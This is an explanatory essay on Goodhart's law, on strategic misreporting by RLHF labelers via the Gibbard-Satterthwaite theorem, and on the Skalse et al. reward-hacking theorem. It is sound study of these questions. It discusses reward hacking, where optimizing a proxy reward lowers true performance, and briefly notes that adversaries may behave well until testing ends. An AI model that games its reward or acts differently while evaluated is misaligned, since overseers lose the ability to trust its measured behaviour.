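# Adversarial and Regressional Goodhart Failures: What Impossibility Theorems Predict

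## Four ways a proxy fails under selection

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the observation in a 1975 article on monetary policy, but most people now know it in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Schools that drill pupils for the exam are a familiar example. The law matters for artificial intelligence because training an AI system largely means adjusting it until a measurable score goes up, and that score is rarely what its developers care about.

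Two impossibility theorems resemble proofs of Goodhart's law. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that almost every voting rule is manipulable, meaning that in at least one situation some voter gains by misreporting their preferences. Skalse and co-authors showed something similar for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns whatever behavior earns it the most reward. Almost any proxy reward can rank some pair of behaviors in the opposite order from the true reward, and they call two such reward functions hackable. But which kind of failure do these theorems show? People say "Goodhart" about both a voter who lies and an entrance exam that partly measures luck. The voter has to know how officials count the votes, but a lucky candidate need not know anything about the marking.

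The goal is what a system's designer wants, and the proxy is the measurable stand-in that the designer selects on. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give each state s of the system a goal value G(s) and a proxy value M(s). The designer cannot act on G directly, and so sets a threshold c and permits only the states in which M(s) is at least c. A higher threshold means more optimization pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) equivalently keeps only the top fraction α of options by proxy score and lets α shrink toward zero. The average of G among the remaining options is what matters in both cases.

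Garrabrant had earlier listed four mechanisms by which that average can disappoint, and the joint paper gives each of them a small model.

### Regressional failure

In regressional failure, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who knows only the candidates' heights and drafts the tallest. Height helps, so the team will beat a randomly chosen one, but it will play worse than the coach expects because some very tall people are poor players.

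In the model M = G + X, the proxy score M is the goal value G plus noise X. Suppose G and X are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and an option scores 4. Because G and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so the option's expected goal value is 2. (The covariance of G and M is 1 and the variance of M is 2, so the regression of G on M has a slope of one half.) A designer who took the score at face value would overestimate the goal value by 2 on average.

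But an option that scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3. The goal still rises with the score, and it goes on rising however hard the designer selects:

| Fraction kept | Average proxy score | Average goal | Average goal if the designer could select on G itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

The shortfall grows down the table, but the designer always gets about 71 percent of what a perfect measure would have delivered. These results depend on the noise being normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum and finds that normal noise has only a very weak effect, while heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are far more common, can have a strong one.

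Statisticians call this disappointment the optimizer's curse, and they correct for it with a Bayes estimate, which shrinks each score toward the typical value. Here that means halving each score, so the designer expects 2 and gets 2. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the designer still picks the same option. Demski and Garrabrant give a case where the correction does improve the choice, in which the proxy equals the goal plus 10 or minus 10, with equal probability. A naive selector will pick only from the options that happened to receive the plus 10. Someone who knows how the error works can nearly always work out which error occurred (a score of −9 almost certainly means a goal value of 1) and can choose among all the options. But Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and they are reliable only if the true situation is among the hypotheses the estimator considers.

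The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that none of this is Goodhart's law. Its author says height was always an imperfect guide and is no worse a guide among the very tall, so no regularity has collapsed. The author grants that the correlation coefficient usually drops within a narrow band of high scores. The argument seems right for the two normals, but the category is still worth keeping. Designers who take scores at face value do overestimate what they will get, and a theorem might turn out to concern only this mild kind of failure.

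### Extremal failure

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches conditions where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, "taller is better" is true over the heights coaches ordinarily see but breaks down far outside that range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, stood 2.72 meters and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to extremal failure.

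A proxy can fail because it rests on an insufficient model of the goal. The proxy equals the goal plus an error term that depends on the state and is tiny wherever the designer collected data. Suppose the goal is s − 0.01s³, and the designer uses s as the proxy after seeing only small values of s. At s = 1 the two differ by 0.01. The goal peaks at about 3.8 near s = 5.8 and falls to zero at s = 10. At s = 12 it is −5.3, while the proxy is still increasing. The same failure occurs in machine learning when someone fits too simple a curve because the higher-order terms looked negligible.

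The other route is a change of regime, in which G = M + x up to some score a and G = M + y beyond it. Their example is an anemometer that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, so the wind does more damage than the reading would predict. With x = 0, y = −5 and a = 3, an option that scores 2.9 is worth 2.9, and one that scores 3.1 is worth −1.9. No amount of data from scores below 3 would reveal the change.

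Demski and Garrabrant compare the shift from regressional to extremal failure with the shift from interpolation to extrapolation. They find extremal failure more worrying because it may not show up under weak selection. A good enough prior would again solve the problem in theory, but they doubt that one can trust a prior to evaluate proposals optimized to score well under that same prior.

### Causal failure

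Causal failure occurs when the designer intervenes on the proxy instead of choosing among existing options. The intervention does not affect the goal, because the causal link between the two was not the one the designer assumed. For example, a coach who hands out high-heeled shoes because tall people play better makes the players taller without improving their play. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. The same correlation is harmless under pure selection, since picking days on which many people carry umbrellas is a good way to find rain.

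Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases by where the designer intervenes. A fever illustrates the first two. An infection raises body temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. Holding the thermometer in cold water is metric manipulation, which changes only the proxy. Taking a pill that only lowers the temperature is an intervention on an intermediary. The reading falls because body temperature has fallen, but the infection continues. In the remaining case, the designer intervenes on a shared cause. Suppose two tests correlate because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill, scores on both tests rise, but the score on one then predicts the score on the other less well. This last case leaves nobody worse off, but further intervention based on either test achieves less.

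Causal failure can occur even when the designer correctly understood the world as it was before acting. For example, suppose someone uses an accurate map of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. If they build a great many in one place, the windmills slow the wind there and the map is no longer accurate.

Causal and regressional failure are not sharply separated in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving a reward model, which is trained on human judgments and whose score is used as the reward for another model. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting on that score then yields longer answers of the same quality. The paper classifies this as causal failure but adds that in its experiments the effect would look much like regressional failure. Under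 Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the label ought to depend on the procedure. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score is selection, and ignoring a shared cause under selection gives worsened regressional or extremal failure. Training a system to write longer answers comes closer to an intervention.

### Adversarial failure

In adversarial failure, an agent with its own aims knows how the proxy is used and acts on it in a way that breaks the proxy's link to the goal. For example, aspiring professional basketball players can lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two cases by where the agent's motive comes from.

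In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a goal and anticipates the designer's selection. The designer uses the proxy M_R = G_R + X, as before. The agent sees this choice and filters the options by M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is the agent's own goal. For example, let G_R, G_A and X each be +1 or −1 at even odds, which makes eight equally likely states. The agent discards the four in which G_A × X is −1. Of the four that remain, G_A is +1 in two and −1 in two, so the filter alone does not favor the agent's goal. The designer then picks the highest proxy score, which requires both G_R and X to be +1. G_A is also +1 in the only remaining state with those values, so the designer's selection serves the agent's goal. When X is continuous, the agent's filter also favors states in which X is far from zero in either direction, which adds noise to the designer's proxy.

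In the other case, the agent has no stake in the proxy until the designer offers a reward. The reward adds M_R to the agent's existing goal, and the agent looks for a cause of M_R that the designer overlooked or assumed was constant. Economists call this the cobra effect, after a story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The story is best treated as a legend. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* reports a search of nineteenth-century newspapers and government files that found rumors of breeding from 1873 onward but no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Naturalists whom the Bombay government consulted in 1887 called the idea "highly improbable." Hanoi in 1902 is a better example. The colonial government paid one cent per rat tail, and officials soon noticed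 live rats without tails, because the catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals to breed.

The Hanoi rat catchers manipulated a metric in the same way a designer might by accident. Manheim and Garrabrant argue more generally that an adversary works through the same three mechanisms that cause failures without one. It worsens regressional failure, steers selection into extreme regions, or intervenes on a cause. The cobra effect can also occur without causal tampering. For example, a surgeon whose pay depends on survival rates can turn away risky patients, which selects on the part of the score unrelated to skill without changing how the surgeon operates.

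The four kinds overlap deliberately. The same forum post includes the complaint that three of them have statistical definitions while "adversarial" refers to agents, and that the category is very broad. Manheim replied that failures among several agents are always single-agent failures with a different origin, either misaligned goals or poor coordination. He addressed the breadth by subdividing the category further. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. On this view, "adversarial" describes who caused the failure, and each adversarial case also needs a label for how it happened. It is disputed whether an AI model without hostile aims can count as the agent that caused the failure.

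### Telling the kinds apart

Three questions do most of the work in a concrete case.

| | Did the error exist before selection began? | Does it change when the proxy changes? | Does anyone exploit knowledge of how the designer uses the proxy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | yes | no | no |
| Extremal | yes, outside the observed range | yes | no |
| Causal | no | yes | no |
| Adversarial | usually no | yes | yes |

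The middle question is whether a rule that predicts the goal from the proxy at ordinary scores, such as "half the score" for the two normals, still holds at much higher scores or when someone raises an option's score by hand. Under regressional failure, the rule still holds in both cases. Under extremal failure, it breaks at high scores even if nobody has intervened, and under causal failure, it breaks when someone raises the score by hand.

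Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* offers a rival scheme based on when the error arose. It separates beliefs that were wrong when the designer formed them, beliefs that were right but went out of date, and beliefs that the designer's own action made false. Processes that optimize against the designer fall into the out-of-date group, along with ordinary changes in the environment. So timing alone can't identify an adversary, and an agent who plants the error early can make it look like noise that was already there.

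Sometimes a causal failure differs from an adversarial one only in who knows what. When a teacher raises the grades in a register, the data look the same whatever the teacher's role. Manheim and Garrabrant count the case as causal if the teacher is also the person using the grades to judge learning, and as adversarial if a school authority uses them to judge the teacher.

The four kinds of failure also tend to appear at different levels of selection pressure. Demski and Garrabrant roughly order them, from lowest pressure to highest, as regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial, and they warn against assuming that success with one kind means success with all of them. Adversarial failures appear late partly because adversaries have a reason to behave well until testing is over.

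### Three strengths of claim

Knowing how a proxy fails doesn't settle how much the failure matters, and results about proxies make different kinds of claims. An existence claim states that at least one case of failure exists. For example, a voting rule is manipulable if a voter could gain by lying in just one possible election, and a proxy is hackable if it ranks just one pair of behaviors in the wrong order. A claim about typical cases states how often failure happens, which requires some account of which cases come up. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* makes such a claim from experiments, reporting that optimizing an imperfect proxy past a critical point often lowers true performance across a wide range of environments and reward functions. A claim about size states how much of the goal is lost.

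None of these claims follows from another without extra premises, and the missing premise is usually about optimization pressure. For example, a proxy might match the goal on all of a million options except the top-scoring one, which it overrates by an enormous amount L. The existence claim is then true, but how often the bad option is chosen depends on the strength of selection. Picking at random selects it one time in a million, picking at random from the top 1 percent by proxy score selects it one time in ten thousand, and maximizing the proxy selects it every time.

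Demski and Garrabrant discuss a bound on the size of the overestimate. If the average error over a trusted distribution of options is at most c, then a random pick from the top fraction f overestimates by at most c/f in expectation. In this example, c is L divided by a million and f is one hundredth, so the bound is L divided by ten thousand, which the overestimate exactly equals. The bound grows without limit as f shrinks, but with the two normals above, the actual overestimate stays far below it.

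*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a quantitative claim about how much information a proxy reward must carry about the true one. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes its expected value does worse than the level of performance people already have. The paper also has a more hopeful result: for any amount of information, there exists a proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent beats that level. This result only establishes that such a proxy exists, so a designer would still have to find it.

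Every claim about the size of a Goodhart effect also needs a baseline. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant separated the cases without fully formalizing the problem, and grades the effect by strength instead. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*'s version, the effect is benign while selection remains useful, weak when further selection becomes useless, and strong when further selection lowers the goal. These grades don't correspond to the four kinds, since a regressional error can be benign, weak or strong depending on its tails. The meaning of "catastrophic" is less settled. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses it to mean that the average goal ends up no higher than it would without selection, but a commenter objected that most people would reserve the word for something much worse than average.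 In the two-normals example, an average goal of 0 would meet the first definition, while the commenter's would need an average of, say, −50.

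## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: strategic reports and their limits

The older of the two impossibility theorems is about elections. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Gibbard (1977) states the theorem in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*: a rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance is manipulable, dictatorial, or unable to elect more than two different candidates. A rule is dictatorial if one fixed voter always gets their favorite among the candidates who can win.

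The theorem has four assumptions:

- The rule is deterministic, so the same ballots always elect the same candidate. This includes ties, which the rule has to break in some fixed way.
- At least three candidates can win. It doesn't matter how many are standing, only how many would win under some set of ballots. With two possible winners, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate.
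- Voters may have any preferences at all, and the rule has to produce a winner for every combination of rankings.
- Strategy-proofness means that honesty is a dominant strategy: whatever the other voters do, an honest ballot serves a voter at least as well as any other ballot. A rule that fails this test even once is manipulable.

### A Borda election

Under the Borda count with four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to the candidate in first place, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Suppose Pia and Quentin both rank the candidates A, B, C, D, and Rosa ranks them B, A, C, D.

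| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pia | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Quentin | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rosa, honest | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with Rosa's honest ballot | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Rosa, strategic | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total with Rosa's strategic ballot | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, A beats B 8 to 7. But if Rosa reports B, C, D, A, then B wins 7 to 6, which she prefers. Her honest ballot already gives B the most points it can, so she gains only by pretending that A is her last choice.

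Rosa needs to know something about the other ballots to do this safely. Suppose the other two had instead ranked the candidates C, A, B, D and A, C, B, D. Rosa's honest ballot would elect A with 7 points to C's 6. Her strategic ballot would elect C, whom she likes less than A, with 7 points to 5 each for A and B.

### Why no rule escapes

One proof works with menus. Suppose that only Pia and Rosa vote. For any ballot that Pia submits, Rosa's menu is the set of candidates that Rosa could get elected by varying her own ballot. Under a strategy-proof rule, the winner must be whichever candidate on the menu Rosa ranks highest, because otherwise she would gain by submitting a different ballot. The same is true of Pia and her menu. The rest takes four steps:

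1. Pia's favorite, x, is always on Rosa's menu. Some pair of ballots elects x. If Rosa submits her ballot from that pair, x is on Pia's menu, so x wins when Pia ranks x first.
2. Rosa's menu depends only on who Pia's favorite is. Suppose two of Pia's possible ballots both rank x first, but Rosa's menu includes z under only one of them. If Rosa ranks z first and x second, that ballot elects z and the other elects x. Pia would then gain by switching to the other ballot.
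3. The menu contains either x alone or every possible winner. Suppose it included y but not z. Let Pia rank x first and z above y, and let Rosa rank z first and y second. Then y wins. But if Pia had ranked z first, z would have won as the favorite of both, and Pia prefers z to y.
4. The menu can't contain x alone when Pia ranks x first and every possible winner when she ranks y first. If it did, a Pia who likes y best and z least could see Rosa elect z, and she would do better by ranking x first and getting x.

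So either Rosa's menu only ever contains Pia's favorite, which makes Pia a dictator, or it always contains everyone, which makes Rosa the dictator. Induction extends the argument to more voters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of menus, which it credits to Barberà and Peleg, to AI training.

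The third step explains what goes wrong under Borda. Pia's and Quentin's ballots give A 6 points, B 4, C 2 and D none. Rosa can add at most 3 points to anyone, so she can elect A or B but not C or D. Her menu is of intermediate size, which gives her some influence but not total control. Most people want this from a vote, but under the theorem's assumptions no strategy-proof rule can give a voter such a menu.

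### Ballots that aren't rankings

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the voting result from a more general theorem about game forms. A game form specifies what each player can do and which outcome follows, but not the players' preferences. Gibbard showed that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. "Trivial" again means that one player can force any possible outcome, or that there are at most two.

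Many systems don't ask for rankings, and then it may be unclear what counts as a lie. In *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the 1973 paper, Vlek notes that a game form can be called manipulable only given an account of which action honestly represents each preference. Under approval voting, for example, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C, and ties go to the candidate later in the alphabet. If the other voters give A and B five approvals each and C two, then approving only A elects A, and approving both A and B elects B. If they instead give B and C five each and A two, approving only A elects C, and approving both A and B elects B. Neither ballot misstates the voter's preferences, but to choose between them the voter has to guess how everyone else will vote.

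Requiring a rule to output a full ranking doesn't help much either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers rules that treat all voters equally and rank one alternative above another whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategy-proof when there are five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, or when there are four alternatives and the number of voters is a multiple of four.

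### An adversarial failure, and an existence claim

Rosa's ballot is a proxy for her preferences. It misrepresents them because she knows how the points add up and wants a different winner from the one the rule would choose if she voted honestly. If all three voters had ranked B first, she would have had no reason to lie. The ballot contains no noise, since she knows what she prefers and fills in the ballot she intends. The failure also doesn't depend on how hard anyone selects for high scores or on conditions outside the range the designer has observed.

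The theorem is therefore about adversarial failure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the mechanism is metric manipulation, as with the thermometer in cold water, because Rosa changes her report but not her preferences. The theorem has no bearing on regressional failure, since a strategy-proof voting rule could still perform badly if voters misjudge the candidates.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a weak existence claim. Four candidates allow 24 rankings, so three voters can have 13,824 combinations of preferences, and the theorem guarantees only that in at least one of them, some voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. We need data to learn how often real elections offer this opportunity and how often voters take it. The unhackability theorem has the same logical form, but it involves no agent who misreports anything.

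### Manipulation need not do harm

The theorem also leaves open whether a strategic report does harm overall. Suppose Pia and Quentin each value A at 10 and B at 9, while Rosa values B at 10 and A at 2. Electing A is worth 22 in total and electing B is worth 28, so Rosa's lie raises total welfare by 6. Now suppose Pia and Quentin value B at 2 instead of 9, and Rosa values A at 9 instead of 2. The lie then lowers the total from 29 to 14. Each voter's ranking is the same in both cases, so the ballots can't be used to tell them apart.

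In the first case, honest voting had already missed the best outcome because rankings don't record how strongly people feel. The theorem doesn't address this second gap between proxy and goal. It concerns whether a voter can get an outcome they prefer by lying, not whether the outcome is good for the group.

Lies can also cancel out or compound. If Pia responds to Rosa's lie by reporting A, C, D, B, then A has 6 points and B and C have 5 each, so A wins, as it would have if everyone had been honest. If Pia and Quentin both report that ranking, A and C tie at 6. A tie-break in favor of C would elect a candidate whom all three voters actually rank below A and B.

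### What each relaxed assumption buys

Restricting which preferences people can have is one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal point on either side. Suppose three colleagues want the office at 19, 21 and 24 degrees, and the rule picks the median of the reported ideals, which is 21. The colleague who wants 24 gains nothing by reporting 30, since the median stays at 21, and reporting less than 21 would only lower it. If the rule took the average instead, that colleague could report 32 and get 24.

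The colleague who wants 24 has an intermediate menu, anything from 19 to 21, but this gives them no reason to lie. The proof needed voters with rankings such as liking 19 and 24 but hating 21, which single-peaked preferences rule out. The median rule even withstands groups who coordinate their lies, a result that Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace to Moulin. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel, and it extends to several dimensions only under restrictive conditions. Taking the median on each dimension separately can fail if what someone wants on one dimension depends on what happens on another.

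Payments can also avoid the impossibility. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, people state how much each option is worth to them in money, the option with the highest total wins, and each person pays for the loss their participation causes everyone else. When electing A is worth 29 in total and electing B is worth 14, Rosa could still get B elected by claiming that it is worth 30 to her. But B is worth 4 to Pia and Quentin together, while A is worth 20, so Rosa would pay 16 for an outcome worth 1 more to her than A. In the other case, where B is better overall, B wins on honest reports, and Rosa pays 2 and gains 8.

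The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people can have any preferences over outcomes. It doesn't apply when outcomes include payments, because everyone prefers to pay less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes VCG-style schemes for training AI models on several people's preferences. It also describes peer prediction, in which payments reward truthful subjective answers even when nobody can check them immediately.

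Adding chance to a voting rule helps less than one might hope. One of Gibbard's examples of a strategy-proof lottery is to draw a ballot at random and elect its first choice. In the Borda example this elects A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and Rosa cannot improve her prospects by lying. Another is to draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. This elects A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6, even though everyone prefers both A and B to C.

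Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that every strategy-proof voting rule that combines ranked ballots with chance is a random mixture of two kinds of rules: those under which only one voter's ballot counts, and those that can elect only one of two fixed candidates. If there are at least three candidates, and a candidate can never win when every voter prefers the same other candidate, the rule must be a random dictatorship, which picks a voter by chance and elects that voter's favorite.

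Random dictatorship gives each voter a share of the influence, so it is fairer than an ordinary dictatorship. But it never elects a compromise candidate whom everyone ranks second. If every voter has a different favorite and they all like the same second choice almost as much, they would all rather have the compromise for certain than take the lottery. Gibbard also proved that if a strategy-proof rule never produces a lottery that every voter likes less than an available alternative, it must have a fixed dictator. He called all of these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to make decisions.

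### People who train a model are voters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of AI outputs, and developers train the model toward the outputs that people prefer. These labelers may disagree, and their combined choices determine how the model behaves. This is quite literally the theorem's setting, with the labelers as voters and the model's behavior as the winner. The one who might report strategically is a labeler, not the model.

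Pooled comparisons work much like a Borda count. A candidate gets one Borda point from a ballot for each candidate ranked below it, and an output similarly gets credit for each rival it beats. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Siththaranjan and colleagues found this implicit Borda count can give annotators reasons to misreport. It adds that annotators become strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule.

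Some bad labels are not strategic. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model both how much effort annotators put in and whether they are truthful. An annotator who clicks at random adds noise, which leads to regressional failure. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only to annotators who want to steer the model.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers of this kind. Each labeler values an output by a weighted sum of its numerical features. A strategic labeler can answer the comparisons as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across labelers.

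They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategy-proof. Their example for the method that maximizes total estimated value has two labelers and two outputs. Output a has features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has features (3/4, 0). One labeler cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the other only about the second, with weights (0, 1). If both report honestly, a has a total value of 1 and b has 3/4, so the model learns to produce a. But if the first-feature labeler reports weights of (1, −1), the apparent total for a falls to 1/2 and the model learns to produce b. That labeler's own value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the other labeler's falls from 1/2 to 0. Like Rosa, the labeler defeats the rival option by pretending to dislike something.

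A single strategic labeler can do far more damage in the worst case. The paper's construction adds a feature that nobody cares about. For example, output a might be worth 0.9999 in total to the honest labelers and nothing to the strategic one, while output b is worth 0.01 to the strategic labeler and nothing to anyone else, but scores 0.99995 on the irrelevant feature. The strategic labeler claims to care only about that feature, and as strongly as the method permits. The apparent total for b is then 0.99995, so b narrowly beats a. Choosing b lowers the actual total from 0.9999 to 0.01 and gains the strategic labeler only 0.01.

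Like the theorem, this is an existence claim, although it also states the size of the effect. The example depends on the honest labelers having weak preferences, since stronger ones would be harder to outweigh. With 101 labelers, each of the 100 honest ones has a preference only a hundredth as strong as the method allows, so one person reporting at full strength can match all of them together.

### The price of strategy-proof training

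Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that requiring a training method to be strategy-proof can have serious drawbacks. They turn any election into a training problem in which each candidate is an output, so a strategy-proof training method would also give a strategy-proof voting rule. That rule would have to be a dictatorship, a rule restricted to two fixed outputs, or a random mixture of these.

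Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite output, worth 1 to them, and all share the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of 9.9, but any dictator would choose a favorite with a total of about 1. Rules restricted to two outputs do no better on average, since with enough possible outputs they will usually exclude the shared second choice. With k labelers, a strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. This bound measures the welfare lost by preventing strategic lies, not the loss the lies themselves would cause.

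If no output can have negative value for anyone, random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the achievable welfare, because each of the k labelers has one chance in k of getting their favorite. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure value relative to answering at random, so a labeler can end up below zero, and they find that the worst-case loss then has no limit. This worst case occurs when a small group feels very strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. They also tested random dictatorship on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Preferences in those datasets didn't conflict in this way, and random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the achievable welfare.

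As a remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error, and taking the median of the labelers' weights on each feature. Their method then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate within those margins. It escapes the lower bound only under the added assumption that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Each labeler then wants every feature either as high or as low as possible, and exaggerating can't move the median in their favor.

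Honesty would be exactly optimal if the method knew the reported weights. It has to estimate them from comparisons, so a labeler may still gain a little by lying. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so four times as many comparisons halve it. But this guarantee requires each labeler's comparisons to cover the whole range of behavior the model might learn, including behavior that only a lie would produce. Ordinary guarantees for this kind of training require coverage only of the best policy.

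The remedy can also reduce welfare. With d features and k labelers, the bound on the loss has one term proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k√(d/n). Increasing n, the number of comparisons, shrinks only the second term. The first arises because the remedy uses a median, while maximizing average welfare requires a mean. In the proof, this term vanishes as the number of labelers grows, which seems too optimistic for lopsided populations. If 60 percent of labelers have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 40 percent have a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 but the median stays at −0.1 however many labelers there are, so the model would minimize a feature it should maximize.

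Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about ordinary pooled RLHF. They also assume that values are weighted sums of features, which excludes many of the preferences that the classical theorem allows and so makes more rules strategy-proof. One such rule decides each comparison by a separate vote. Pooled RLHF works this way if the training comparisons match the ones the model will face and labelers always choose the response they prefer. If labelers choose their preferred response only, say, 70 percent of the time, they have an incentive to lie, because a labeler can gain by choosing it every time.

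This is consistent with the earlier examples because the models use the labels differently. In those examples, the policy maximizes the total estimated value, so a small exaggeration can change the output completely. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the AI in effect answers each comparison as a randomly chosen labeler would. A labeler can shift the probabilities only by voting, and an honest vote shifts them in the direction the labeler prefers. The incentive to lie seems to depend partly on how hard the developer optimizes the pooled score.

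Developers who can check the answers later have one more option. Hao and Duan consider a navigation platform whose users report how likely it is that a road is congested. Users may exaggerate to gain influence, but road sensors later show whether the road was congested, and the platform then gives more weight to users who were accurate. This scheme makes honest reporting optimal, and its total shortfall over T rounds, compared with relying on the most accurate user throughout, grows only as √T. After 10,000 rounds, the average shortfall per round is a tenth of what it was after 100. Under the median rule, the shortfall per round never disappears, because even when everyone is honest, the median doesn't give full weight to the most accurate user. The scheme works for reports about facts but not for reports about taste, such as which of two poems a labeler prefers, because no sensor can check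 those.

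## The unhackability theorem: when two reward functions must disagree

Even if every labeler is honest, the developer's proxy reward only approximates the goal. The second impossibility theorem is about that approximation. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove that it is nearly always possible for a search for higher proxy reward to lead to worse behavior.

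### Hackable, trivial and equivalent rewards

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions. At each step, the system takes an action, receives a reward that depends on the current state and the action, and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ < 1, so later rewards count for less. The value J of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

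Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward function and a true reward function are unhackable if switching to a policy with more proxy reward can never reduce the true reward. A switch that leaves either reward unchanged doesn't count as a disagreement.

A reward function is trivial if every policy in the set has the same value under it. Two reward functions are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order. A trivial reward can't contradict any other reward, and equivalent rewards can't contradict each other, but neither case helps a designer who wants a simpler stand-in for the goal. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that only three changes to a reward function always preserve the order of policies. None of the three lets the designer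 leave out anything that matters. They are multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it back on leaving, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

The useful case would be a proxy that ignores some distinctions but never reverses one, which the 2022 paper calls a simplification. Ordinary functions can be related this way. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's later summary of the paper, gives the example of tanh(x), which rises everywhere, and max(x, 0), which is flat below zero and rises above it. These functions never put two numbers in opposite orders, even though the second ignores every difference between negative numbers. Reward functions can't have this relationship because expected reward is linear.

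### Visit counts

A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Skalse and colleagues use a small environment that can be pictured as a robot moving between two rooms, 0 and 1. The robot starts in either room with equal probability, and at each step it chooses which room to be in next. The discount factor is one half.

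| Policy | In 0, choose 0 (reward 0) | In 0, choose 1 (reward 3) | In 1, choose 0 (reward 2) | In 1, choose 1 (reward 1) | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always choose room 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose room 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times its reward. Always choosing room 1, for example, is worth 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 3. In general, J(π) is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states s and actions a, where F is the visit count under π. This holds however complicated the policy is, so for every reward function, a policy's value is linear in its visit counts.

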